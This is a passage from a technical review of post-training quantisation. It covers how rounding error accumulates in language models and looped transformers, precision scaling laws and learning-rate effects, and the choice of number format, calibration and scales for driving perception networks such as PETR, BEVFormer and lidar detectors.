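Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured the gains in Qwen3, a family of open language models. They rounded the weights to 3 bits with GPTQ, a PTQ method that adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error. To find the error that a block adds, they ran the original network's activations through the quantised block. To find how a block changes the error it inherits, they ran the quantised network's activations through the original block. A recursion of the same form as the one above, with a separate measured gain for each block, closely reproduced the observed error.

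Error inherited from earlier layers outweighed new error in the early, middle and late parts of the networks. In the middle layers, the smaller models kept amplifying the inherited error, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it slightly, apart from isolated peaks. The larger models also added less new error in most layers. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy that each model kept.

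| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Zhou and colleagues count only accuracy above chance. On a test with four choices, where chance is 25%, a fall from 65% to 55% keeps 30 of the 40 points above chance, or 75%. None of the 4-bit models would meet a 99% limit by this stricter measure. At 2 bits, a larger model size no longer helped.

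Larger models in such families lose less accuracy than smaller ones, at least down to 3 bits, even though they are generally deeper as well as wider. Depth is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy loss unless one also knows the gain.

Looped transformers come closer to isolating the effect of depth, because they run the same blocks several times, which adds depth without adding weights. *LoopQuant* (2026) compared two such models, of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with versions that used 4-bit weights and activations. Under conventional PTQ, the error built up over the passes, with periodic spikes. In one case the relative error exceeded 1.2 for several layers after the first pass, so the error was larger than the signal. A detector that uses its features from one camera image to process the next could in principle accumulate error over time in a similar way.

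#### Why trained networks amplify less than expected

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network with an untrained one of the same design. When the weights of the trained network, the 64-block Qwen3-32B, were rounded to a 4-bit floating-point format without calibration, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. When a version with random weights was rounded, the relative error in its final activations was 6.7 times that of the trained version. Rounding changed the individual weights by almost the same proportion in both versions, so something the network acquired in training kept the error down.

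They found the cause with an exact identity. If e is the error a block inherits and Δ the error in its own contribution, then

|e + Δ|² = |e|² + |Δ|² + 2 e·Δ

The last term is negative when the new error points partly against the old one. Suppose the inherited error has length 10 and the new one has length 3. If both point the same way, the total is 13. If they are at right angles, it is 10.4. If the new error points slightly against the old one, with a cosine of −0.15, the total stays at 10, so even slight opposition is enough to stop the growth.

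In the trained model, this opposition cancelled 63% of the squared relative error that the blocks would otherwise have added. Growth of the signal with depth removed another 18%. With random weights, the two effects together removed less than 0.1%. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposition in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative error nearly tripled, and when they reversed it, the error rose more than eightfold. The opposition came almost entirely from how blocks responded to inputs that already contained errors, rather than from the rounded weights. It persisted when they quantised activations instead of weights, and when they quantised both.

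This is good evidence of a mechanism, but an average gain below 1 does not rule out rare failures, which matter for safety. At about 0.28% of text positions, the correction failed and the activations strayed far from the original's. Chen and colleagues excluded these positions from their main statistics, examined them separately, and found that some, though not all, led to wrong outputs. The experiments also cover only language transformers, and a convolutional detector might correct its errors more or less well.

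### Harder tasks and closer decisions

A classifier scores each class and picks the highest. The gap between the top two scores is called the margin, and rounding changes the answer only if it shifts this gap by more than the margin. Suppose rounding shifts the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image with a margin of 0.3 then has about a 0.1% chance of a changed answer, and one with a margin of 0.05 has a 31% chance. If no gap shifts by more than ε, only answers for images with margins below ε can change. A task with twice as many of these images can therefore have up to twice as many changed answers from the same amount of rounding error.

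For a detector, the equivalent of a margin is the difference between its confidence in an object and the threshold for reporting it. Small, distant or half-hidden objects tend to score close to the threshold, so the detector is most likely to stop reporting these. Its estimates of position, size and speed have no margin, so any error in them appears in the output.

Language models have an advantage at this last step that detectors may only partly share. In Qwen3-32B, rounding turned the final activation vector by about 12.5 degrees. The score for each token (a word or part of a word) depends on the angle between this vector and the token's own weight vector, and that angle changed by only 0.16 degrees on average. In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the turn has no effect on the angle to any one token. Assuming that the turn is equally likely to go in any direction, Chen and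 colleagues derive that the change in angle is smaller than the turn by a factor of about √(π(d − 1)/2) for d dimensions. For Qwen3-32B, the formula gives 90, and the measured factor was 79. For a detector that describes each object with 256 numbers, it gives only 20.

Even with this protection, the model's top-ranked next token changed at 8 to 13% of positions, far more than expected from the small drop in benchmark accuracy. Many of the changes were presumably between nearly equal candidates, or replaced one wrong answer with another.

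The evidence that harder tasks lose more is mixed. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 3 bits, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy above chance fell to 90% of the original on commonsense questions, 77% on knowledge questions and 77% on reasoning. In the smallest model, it fell to 55%, 16% and 21%. Smaller margins explain only part of this, because the amount of noise also varied by task. On a set of school mathematics problems, the activations lined up more closely with the rounding errors, so the same rounded weights produced more noise than they did on ordinary text. Similarly, a driving team that used a calibration set of easy motorway scenes could misjudge the noise at crowded junctions.

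Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because CIFAR-100 uses images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten. Armeniakos and colleagues list one approximate-multiplier method that its designers tested with six networks on both datasets. Average accuracy was unchanged on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.27 points on CIFAR-100. But among the four networks with the same energy saving on both datasets, two lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100 and two lost less. These results support the margin argument only weakly, and none of these tasks is as hard as finding a pedestrian in a street scene.

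#### Spare capacity

If a network has more weights than its task needs, some may be partly redundant, so an error in one matters less. A harder task would reduce this redundancy. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that larger models tolerate more rounding, but there is no agreed measure of spare capacity that would predict the accuracy loss.

Small, efficient networks are a natural test because their designers have already removed much of the redundancy. Armeniakos and colleagues list a method that skips computations that are unlikely to matter. On ImageNet, it lowered the accuracy of the large VGG-16 network by 1.43 points while saving 24% of the energy, and that of the compact MobileNetV2 by 2.70 points while saving 15%. MobileNetV2 needs about 47 times fewer operations but has 35 convolutional layers to VGG-16's 13, so error accumulating across layers could explain some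 of the difference. Armeniakos and colleagues suggest that compact networks are more sensitive to approximation, but say that researchers have tested too few of them to be sure.

### More training data

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, gave the data argument its best-known form. They trained language models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the weights with GPTQ. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct next token. For a model trained at 16 bits or more, their formula for cross-entropy after PTQ is

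L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E + δ

δ = C · (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) · e^(−P / γ₃)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other letters, apart from δ, are fitted constants. The first three terms of L give the original model's loss, and δ is the loss added by PTQ. More data therefore improves the original model but also makes rounding more harmful.

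The fitted exponents are 0.51 for data and 0.34 for model size, and the constant for bits, γ₃, is 0.59. Ten times the data multiplies the damage by 3.2, while ten times the parameters at the same amount of data divides it by 2.2. If both grow tenfold, the damage still rises by about 45%. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by 5.4, as much as a 28-fold increase in data would. By the same fit, the damage at 8 bits is nearly 900 times smaller than at 4, so Kumar and colleagues expect the data effect to be irrelevant at 8 bits for any realistic amount of training. In heavily trained models, they found that the data effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

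The formula fitted their measurements closely, and the same pattern appeared with two other PTQ methods. In the smallest model, further training eventually made the severely rounded version worse while the original kept improving. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the architecture and dataset, and that they did not test the models on practical tasks. Their suggested explanations, including that training on more data compresses more information into the weights, are conjecture, and they call their longer discussion of causes speculative.

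#### The role of the learning rate

More data in these experiments also meant longer training, so the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, followed a different schedule. The learning rate usually falls towards zero in the last phase of training. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, show that this phase accounts for much of the damage from quantisation. They quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of open language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, damage from 4-bit rounding rose early, then stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. It rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall. By then the model had seen over 3,000 tokens per parameter, about three times the highest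 ratio that Kumar and colleagues tested.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then repeated the 2024 comparison with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. When the learning rate fell gradually throughout training, as in the original comparison, damage again grew with the amount of training data. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. In a separate test, 160-million-parameter models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens all ended with similar damage.

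Some of the data effect remains. Kumar and colleagues had already tried a different schedule on their 30-million-parameter model and still found that the loss grew with data, and the 70-million-parameter model in the later test also showed some growth. But the 2024 exponent of 0.51 for data probably mixes the effects of data and learning rate, so it is a poor basis for forecasting another network's loss.

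Curvature offers a likely explanation. Near the end of training, a small change Δw in the weights raises the training loss by about

½ · Δwᵀ H Δw

where H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. If the curvature triples, the same rounding error does three times the damage. In a 160-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that curvature jumped as the learning rate fell, much as the quantisation damage did. They present the causal link as a hypothesis.

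It also suggests remedies that need no extra bits. Among models with similar original accuracy, those trained with higher learning rates were damaged less by compression. Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped. In one experiment, the averaged model was worse than conventionally finished models before compression but better than all of them when compressed to 3 bits.

#### Later scaling laws

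Work since 2024 has mostly kept the idea that precision can be traded against model size, but has changed the formulas. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) reports a considerably better fit with a simpler law. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) covers QAT with 4-bit weights and activations. Increasing the data from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the quantisation error by 22% on average, far less than the 220% implied by the 2024 law for PTQ. Using a separate scale for each small group of values, instead of one for a large group, removed nearly half of the error. The gap between 22% and 220% suggests that retraining can weaken the effect of data, but the QAT and PTQ studies used different methods, so it does not show how much QAT alone would reduce the error.

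Kumar and colleagues also proposed that a network trained with few bits behaves like a smaller one, with an effective size of N(1 − e^(−P/γ)). In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters that they trained with QAT. The formula fitted well, but the constant γ depended on the number format. At about 4 bits, the effective size was 67% of the full parameter count with evenly spaced values and 72% with values placed to suit the weights. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) keeps the effective size and adds a separate term for errors in the training updates.

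*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives such effects mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Rounding errors of fixed size, as with integers, reduce both the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Errors proportional to the value, as with floating-point numbers, reduce only the effective amount of data. This result supports the general form of the training laws, but it concerns low-precision training and does not explain why damage from post-training quantization (PTQ) might grow with data.

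All these experiments used language models. The nearest published counterpart for images is an earlier scaling law by Frantar and colleagues for pruned transformers, which covers both vision and language. There does not appear to be an equivalent law for PTQ damage in vision networks. Language models are usually trained on each piece of text about once, so longer training means more data. Perception networks are typically trained on the same images many times, so a team can lengthen training without collecting new data. The team cannot determine from the language results whether longer training or more data would make compression harder.

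### Separating depth, width, size and data

Published comparisons often change several of these factors at once. Doubling the number of similar layers doubles the number of weights, while doubling the number of channels in every layer roughly quadruples it, so "a larger model" can mean different things. The table lists what varied in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | What varied | What happened |
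|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes in *LoopQuant* | Depth, with the same weights | Error built up under conventional PTQ |
| Qwen3 models in Zhou and colleagues | Depth, width and parameters | Larger models lost less at 3 and 4 bits |
| Same data, larger models in Kumar and colleagues | Model size | Damage fell |
| Same model, more data in Kumar and colleagues | Data, training length and learning-rate history | Damage rose |
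| Changed schedule in Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | Data and training length, with a late fall in learning rate | Damage rose less, or not at all |
| VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 in Armeniakos and colleagues | Depth, parameters and design | The deeper but much smaller network lost more |

Bit width can also differ between the networks being compared. Armeniakos and colleagues list one series of ResNets with approximate multipliers in which the accuracy loss rose from 0.32 points at 8 layers to 1.21 at 26. The weights also went from 6 bits to 4, so the series provides little evidence about the effect of depth.

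An extra layer can raise the accuracy loss if everything else stays the same, but extra width or better training can more than make up for it. Claims that deep networks compress badly, or that large ones compress well, are therefore useful only with details of the rest of the design.

### What the field has tested on

Research on approximate hardware has relied heavily on easy tests. In their 2022 survey, Armeniakos and colleagues found that 30% of accuracy evaluations used LeNet, a 1998 network that reads handwritten digits. ResNets accounted for 27% and VGG networks for 19%. LeNet needs about 0.34 million multiply-accumulate operations per image, while VGG-16 on ImageNet needs 15.5 billion, about 45,000 times as many. Of the approximation studies, 44% included networks that need fewer than 100 million operations.

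The methods often looked better on these tests than on harder ones. Energy savings tended to be smaller with larger datasets and when the original network already used 8 bits instead of 32. More than 30% of the studies started from weights of at least 16 bits, although 8 bits was already normal in accelerators. A team whose network is already quantised would therefore not get all of the savings those studies report.

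Studies were moving to harder datasets when the survey ended. Between 2016/17 and 2020/21, the share that used ImageNet rose from 24 to 42%, and the share that used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fell from 38 to 14%. LeNet's share of newer work is probably lower. However, ImageNet tests whether a network can name the main object in a picture, and few of the survey's results concern driving. The driving results include traffic-sign datasets and Autopilot, a network with five convolutional layers that lost 0.06 points for a 76% energy saving at 32 bits. Autopilot needs only 2.2 million operations, so a team can infer very little from that result about a six-camera detector.

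Language-model studies test large networks, but on tasks very different from driving. BEVFormer, a driving network, has at least been measured at three sizes, and the results are relevant to the choice of number format.

### A scaling check on one's own network

A team can measure the trend by training two or three sizes of its own network on a quarter, a half and all of its data, then compressing each trained network. With three sizes, if the smaller two need a half and a quarter of the full network's computation per image, the nine training runs take about as much computation as three full runs, one of which the team needs anyway. Leaving out some of the larger combinations reduces the computation further.

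The shares of training data should consist of whole drives rather than randomly chosen images. Successive images are nearly identical, so a random quarter of them would contain almost as much variety as the full set. Every run should use the same learning-rate schedule, scaled to its length, and end at the same learning rate. The calibration set, conversion software and test images should stay fixed.

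If each run makes the same number of passes over its data, runs on larger shares of the data also take more training steps. The team can separate the effects of data and training length with one extra run that trains a network on a quarter of the data for as many steps as the full run. If its accuracy loss from compression is similar to the full run's, longer training is the likelier cause. If the loss is closer to that of the ordinary quarter run, the additional data probably matters more. The team can isolate the effect of depth by adding one network with more layers of the same width.

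At 8 bits, the accuracy loss may be too small to show a trend, so the team should test one or two lower bit widths as well as the intended one. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing at the width where networks differ most, which was 3 bits in their case. The lower widths reveal trends but do not replace a measurement at the intended width. For each network, the team should record the increase in the training loss on held-out images, which changes more smoothly than mAP, and the recall for the objects and distances that have their own limits.

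A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Suppose 4-bit quantisation lowers a detector's mAP by 0.10 points when it is trained on a quarter of the data, 0.15 with half and 0.22 with all of it. The loss grows by about half with each doubling, so with four times today's data it would reach roughly 0.5 points. If the original mAP were 40 points, a 99% limit would allow a loss of 0.4, so the current network would pass but one trained on four times the data would probably fail. Differences this small can arise by chance, so the team should repeat the runs that need the least compute with different random starting weights before trusting the slope.

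Comparing activations takes even less work, because it needs no labels or additional training. Engineers run the original and compressed networks on the same images and record the relative error after each block. A steady rise through the middle of the network suggests amplification, while a sudden jump suggests that one block may need more bits. Engineers should check the worst images as well as the average, because Chen and colleagues found rare failures.

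If the accuracy loss from compression grows with the amount of training data, repeating the largest training run with a higher final learning rate or averaged weights is worth trying before giving every layer more bits. Either change might slightly reduce the original network's accuracy, so the useful comparison is between the compressed versions.

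## Choosing the number format

Once the budget is set, the team has to decide how many bits each layer gets and what range of values those bits cover. The range can matter more than the number of bits. Two 8-bit versions of the same lidar detector, described below, scored 21.7 and 60.1 out of 100, while the 32-bit original scored 60.3.

### Clipping or rounding

An n-bit grid that runs from −r to r has steps of about s = 2r / 2ⁿ. If rounding errors spread evenly over each step, the mean squared error is

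error ≈ s² / 12 + c

where c is the average squared distance by which values fall outside the range, with values inside it counting as zero. Widening the range reduces c but increases s.

If a few activations are extreme, a grid that covers the full range can be too coarse for the rest. Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, found this in an occupancy network, which divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and labels each one as free or as part of an object. In one layer, 99.9% of the activations were no larger than 6.0, but the largest was 206.6. An 8-bit grid reaching 206.6 has steps of about 1.6, so nearly all the activations are rounded to about five levels. Que and colleagues clipped everything above 32, which reduced the steps to 0.25 and gave the same activations about 25 levels. Quantising this part of the network in this way, without retraining, lowered the network's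 mIoU from 32.19 to 31.6.

This clipping is hard to justify by the formula alone. Cutting 206.6 to 32 adds a squared error of about 30,000, so clipping lowers the mean squared error only if fewer than about one activation in 140,000 is that large. But squared error is a poor guide if later layers depend only on whether the value is large.

Extreme values often carry information in lidar networks. *LiDAR-PTQ* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of setting the range when quantising CenterPoint, a network that sorts lidar points into a grid seen from above. Entropy calibration, which usually works well for camera images, clips extreme values to preserve the overall distribution. Max-min calibration covers every value in the calibration data. On Waymo's public driving dataset, the network's average precision, weighted by how well it judged each object's heading, fell from 60.32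 to 21.65 with entropy calibration and to 52.91 with max-min.

About 90% of the grid cells are empty, so entropy calibration fitted the range mostly to zeros. The coordinates the network processes also grow with distance, so clipping does the most damage far from the car. The table gives the scores for vehicles.

| Distance | 32-bit | 8-bit, entropy | 8-bit, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 88.8 | 60.0 | 87.1 |
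| 30–50 m | 65.2 | 22.5 | 57.5 |
| Over 50 m | 38.1 | 5.9 | 23.0 |

Even with max-min calibration, the score fell by 40% for objects beyond 50 metres, compared with 2% for those within 30 metres. Under the EU formula described earlier, a shuttle with standing passengers may have to react to another vehicle from 60 metres away, so a team should check the calibration separately for distant objects.

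Zhou and colleagues recovered almost all of the loss in three steps. They first searched for the step size that minimised the error in each layer, which raised the overall score from 52.91 to 58.39. They then adjusted the scales to bring the final detections closer to the original network's, raising the score to 59.40. Finally, they optimised whether each weight rounded up or down, which brought it to 60.12. The final network kept 99.7% of the original score, although its first and last layers stayed at full precision.

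### Scales per tensor and per channel

A layer's weights or activations form a tensor, an array of numbers. The simplest scheme uses one scale for the whole tensor. If the weights of one channel reach 4 and those of another reach only 0.1, an 8-bit scale that fits the first channel has steps of about 0.03, so the second channel's weights get only seven levels. With its own scale, the second channel could use the whole 8-bit range.

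Separate scales are cheap for the weights of each output channel but not for the activations of each input channel. With integers q, one output is approximately

y ≈ s_w · s_x · Σ q_w · q_x

The processor adds up the integer products, then multiplies the sum once by the two scales. The weight scale s_w can therefore differ between output channels with almost no extra computation. If the activation scale s_x differed between input channels, the processor would have to rescale every product before adding it. Engineers usually give weights one scale per channel and activations one scale per layer, which makes activations more sensitive to extreme values.

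Two methods developed for language models work around this limit. SmoothQuant divides activation channels that have large values by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the result before rounding unchanged. QuaRot multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix and the weights by its inverse, which spreads a large value in one channel into moderate values across many. Both help when a few channels have unusually large values, but neither was enough for PETR, the camera detector discussed below.

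### Calibration data

More calibration data can make a quantised network less accurate. In *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT*, Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma (2026) quantised PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, for KITTI, an older driving dataset. They used max-min calibration and kept the first layer at 32 bits. mAP was 23.82 points lower with 4,096 calibration frames than with four. Extra frames can widen a max-min range but never narrow it, and a wider range makes rounding coarser. This network lost more accuracy from coarse rounding than from clipping.

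Four calibration frames work here because they are unlikely to contain the most extreme values, but the clipping limit then depends on which frames are chosen. Fuengfusin and colleagues found that the number of frames affected easy and hard objects similarly. This is reassuring, but KITTI's hard objects do not cover every rare case on the road.

Searching for a good range is more dependable. *Point4bit* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chose ranges that minimised squared error for CenterPoint on nuScenes. Varying the number of calibration frames among 64, 256 and 1,024 changed the 8-bit mAP by at most 0.04 points, and the 4-bit mAP by 0.42. For another lidar detector, VoxelNeXt, simple 8-bit rounding lowered mAP from 60.53 to 42.48, but the same rounding with a searched range gave 60.40.

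### PETR and its shared scale

PETR is a family of networks that detect objects in 3D from several cameras. For each image location, PETR computes a positional embedding, a list of numbers describing the 3D points that could appear there. It adds this embedding to the image features, element by element, and a transformer uses the sums to find objects.

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *FQ-PETR* that the embeddings span about ±130 and the image features only about ±4. An 8-bit grid that covers both has steps of 260 / 256, or about 1.02. The features can then take at most nine levels, from −4 to 4 steps, so their 8-bit values hold only about 3 bits of information. Values of 0.6 and 1.4, for example, become the same number. Because most features are close to zero, Yu and colleagues count only three to five levels as effectively used. With a separate scale, the features could use all 256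 levels, in steps of about 0.03.

#### Attention scores

PETR's second problem is in the softmax, the function by which a transformer decides how much attention to give each input. It turns a score xᵢ into a weight:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Attention weights depend exponentially on the differences between scores. PETR's scores span such a wide range that Yu and colleagues give 5 as a representative step size. With steps of 5, scores of 12.4 and 7.6 both round to 10, so the two inputs receive equal attention when the first should receive about 120 times as much as the second. Scores of 12.4 and 12.6 should produce almost equal attention, but they round to 10 and 15, which gives the second input about 150 times the attention of the first.

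#### The size of the loss

Yu and colleagues report that ordinary 8-bit quantisation reduces mAP by up to 20.8%, but their results include larger losses. StreamPETR, a version of PETR that also uses earlier images, fell from 49.51 to 18.72 with SmoothQuant, a loss of 30.8 points or 62%. PETR itself fell from 31.42 to 20.67 with SmoothQuant and to 22.81 with QuaRot. Leaving only the softmax inputs unquantised raised these two scores to 24.90 and 27.10, so quantising those inputs accounts for less than half of each loss.

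#### The remedies

FQ-PETR replaces PETR's positional embedding. The original embedding takes several points along each pixel's line of sight, scales their coordinates to between 0 and 1, and applies the inverse sigmoid, ln(p / (1 − p)), whose magnitude becomes very large near 0 and 1. The replacement uses one point per pixel, at a fixed depth of 30 metres, and interpolates between three learned vectors for each axis. An interpolated value cannot exceed the larger of its two neighbours, so the numbers stay small. The embeddings now span about ±30, which gives the image features about 35 levels instead of nine. Quantising the embedding alone had lowered PETR's mAP from 31.42 to 27.66. With the new embedding, the same step lowered it only from 31.49 to 31.40.

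In FQ-PETR, Yu and colleagues quantise the softmax's input scores after subtracting the largest score from each, instead of before. Software normally does this subtraction to prevent overflow, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Every score is then zero or negative, and anything below −20 has almost no weight, so the 8-bit grid only has to cover −20 to 0. Its steps are about 0.16, so rounding changes the exponential of a score by at most about 8%. Cutting the range off at −10 lowered mAP by about two points, and extending it to −30 brought no improvement.

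The third change is to how the network computes functions such as the exponential, which many chips look up in a table. A single evenly spaced table needed 256 entries to avoid any accuracy loss. FQ-PETR uses two tables of 32 entries, the first of which assigns more of the second table's entries to the steep parts of the curve. This lowered mAP by 0.06 points.

The table gives mAP on nuScenes with QuaRot, the better of the two conversion methods.

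| Network | Original, 32-bit | Original, 8-bit | Redesigned, 32-bit | Redesigned, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 31.42 | 22.81 | 31.49 | 31.46 |
| PETRv2 | 41.00 | 19.20 | 41.86 | 41.69 |
| MV2d-T | 45.30 | 28.17 | 46.38 | 46.25 |
| StreamPETR | 49.51 | 19.97 | 50.48 | 50.12 |

With QuaRot, all four redesigned networks lose less than 1% of their mAP at W8A8, and each 8-bit version scores higher than the original did at 32 bits. With SmoothQuant, three of the four lose between 2 and 3%. Even with QuaRot, MV2d-T loses 1.4% of its NDS, so it would fail a requirement to keep 99% of that score. On a desktop graphics card, the 8-bit PETR produced 27.6 results a second, compared with 7.1 for the 32-bit original, and used about a quarter of the memory.

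To get these gains, Yu and colleagues had to retrain the network rather than just convert it, because the new embedding changes what the network computes. Retraining took 24 passes through the data on four graphics cards, and a carmaker would have to repeat its validation as it would for any new network. Retraining still gave more accuracy for the amount of training than QAT on the old design, which reached an mAP of only 30.3 after 24 passes and did not improve after 36.

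#### A conflicting result

*QD-BEV* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a much smaller loss in what appears to be one of the same PETR networks. With 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), the network's mAP fell from 31.7 to 29.0. In *Q-PETR* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of FQ-PETR, a network with the same starting score fell to 15.7. The difference may be because the two teams quantised different operations. Zhang and colleagues used a separate weight scale for each channel, and they may have left the softmax or the addition of embeddings in floating point. A published "8-bit" result is therefore hard to use without a list of the operations that stayed at higher precision.

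### BEVFormer at three sizes

Unlike PETR, BEVFormer first combines its camera images into a top-down map. Zhang and colleagues tested its Tiny, Small and Base versions on nuScenes. At 32 bits, these versions had an NDS of 35.4, 47.9 and 51.7, respectively. The table gives their mAP in points out of 100.

| Format | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.2 | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| W8A8, PTQ | 24.8 | 36.6 | 38.4 |
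| W6A6, PTQ | 20.3 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| W4A6, PTQ | 14.6 | 22.8 | 7.6 |
| W4A4, PTQ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| W4A6, QAT with distillation | 25.5 | 37.4 | 40.6 |

At 8 bits, Base, the largest model, lost 7.7% of its mAP, compared with 1.6% for Tiny and 1.1% for Small. Base was the most accurate of the three at 32 and 8 bits, but it fell behind Small at 6 bits and behind Tiny with 4-bit weights.

This is the opposite of the trend in language models, where larger models lost less. But size may not be the cause. Base has only about 17% more weights than Small, but it processes images with 56% more pixels. Tiny also has a different backbone, the part that extracts features from images.

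The PETR tests in *Q-PETR* help to separate the effects of network design and image size. Two versions with a ResNet-50 backbone lost 40 and 50% of their mAP at 8 bits. With V2-99, a backbone that gave higher 32-bit scores, the loss was 71% on small images and 72% on images with four times as many pixels. The design of the network therefore seems to matter more than image size, at least in PETR. Neither PETR nor BEVFormer supports the assumption that a larger perception network is safer to quantise. MLPerf's 99% limit applies to the Tiny version of BEVFormer, so it gives little indication of how much accuracy the Base version would lose.

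#### Which modules caused the loss

Zhang and colleagues also quantised BEVFormer one module at a time, apparently at W4A6. The neck combines image features from several resolutions, the encoder turns them into the map, and the decoder finds objects in that map.

| Quantised module | Tiny mAP | Small mAP | Base mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Backbone | 21.2 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
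| Neck | 25.2 | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Encoder | 18.1 | 29.8 | 16.0 |
| Decoder | 25.1 | 36.9 | 41.6 |
| All four | 14.5 | 22.8 | 7.5 |

The low precision reduces accuracy in the encoder and backbone but has almost no effect in the neck and decoder. In Base, the encoder alone accounts for most of the loss. An obvious next step would be a mixed version with more bits in the encoder and backbone, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work.

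#### What retraining recovered

Ordinary QAT quantises the whole network at once and then trains it. This failed for Base, whose mAP at W4A6 was 7.1, slightly lower than with PTQ. Quantising the backbone, neck, encoder and decoder in turn, with training after each, raised the mAP to 37.6.

Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, here the 32-bit original, added another three points. Zhang and colleagues compared the two networks' image features and map features. They multiplied the two differences at each map location, so the penalty is largest where both differences are large. Tiny and Small ended slightly above their original mAP, while Base kept 97.6% of its original mAP.

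The gains for Tiny and Small do not mean that quantisation improved the networks. Tiny went through about 80 more passes of training, which might also have improved the 32-bit version. The method worked less well on other designs. PETR and another camera detector, BEVDepth, each lost about 9% of their mAP at W4A6.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the networks with delay included. Base scored 13.6 at 32 bits, 29.0 at W8A8 and 33.7 at W4A6 after retraining. The retrained Small scored highest, at 35.0. For a vehicle with a similar processor, the smaller network at low precision would have been the better choice, even though Base led on still images.

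NVIDIA offers an 8-bit BEVFormer as a deployment example, but its *BEVFormer Model Overview* (2025) lists no accuracy scores, so a team using the model would have to measure the accuracy loss itself.

### Lidar and occupancy at 8 and 4 bits

Lidar networks can now run at 8 bits with almost no accuracy loss on standard test data, and recent work has moved on to 4 bits. Wang and colleagues tested Point4bit on three detectors, using nuScenes and measuring mAP. They also tested it on LargeKernel3D, which labels every lidar point, using SemanticKITTI and measuring mIoU.

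| Network | 32-bit | W8A8 | W4A8 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 58.45 | 58.48 | 57.46 | 56.97 |
| VoxelNeXt | 60.53 | 60.50 | 59.27 | 58.97 |
| PillarNeXt | 62.51 | 62.44 | 61.27 | 60.89 |
| LargeKernel3D | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 70.0 |

Simple rounding to 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) cut CenterPoint's mAP to 29.46, and Point4bit recovers most of that loss. It protects the weights that most affect the detection error and treats activations differently depending on where they occur. The strongest activations lie almost entirely on objects, so Point4bit divides their range into several intervals, each with its own scale.

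Wang and colleagues report a 4-bit loss of less than 1.5%, but this figure is in percentage points. CenterPoint at W4A4 loses 2.5% of its original mAP. None of the three detectors would meet a 99% limit with 4-bit weights, though LargeKernel3D would. The losses also differ by class. In CenterPoint at W4A4, average precision fell by 1.3% for cars and by 9.7% for bicycles (from 39.35 to 35.55).

The label "4-bit" also understates the information the method needs for each value. Each interval has its own 16 levels, so the processor needs both the value's 4-bit code and the interval it belongs to. Wang and colleagues had not achieved an actual speed-up at W4A4, because the software for these lidar networks lacked mature 4-bit support on vehicle processors such as NVIDIA's Orin. For now, the 4-bit scores indicate what accuracy may be possible, and 8 bits remains the practical choice for such networks.

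Occupancy networks are harder to quantise. After the clipping described above, Que and colleagues ran the whole network on a small programmable chip and tested it on Occ3D, a set of occupancy labels for nuScenes. Its mIoU was 29.88, or 92.8% of the 32-bit score. They kept the step that projects camera features into the map at 16 bits because using 8 would have lowered mIoU by another 9.4 points. The score for bicycles fell from 11.5 to 5.5. The same 8-bit network had an mIoU of 31.43 in a software simulation, so about two thirds of the total loss appeared only on the real chip. The board used less than 7 watts during inference but needed about 1.3 seconds per set of images, far too long for driving.

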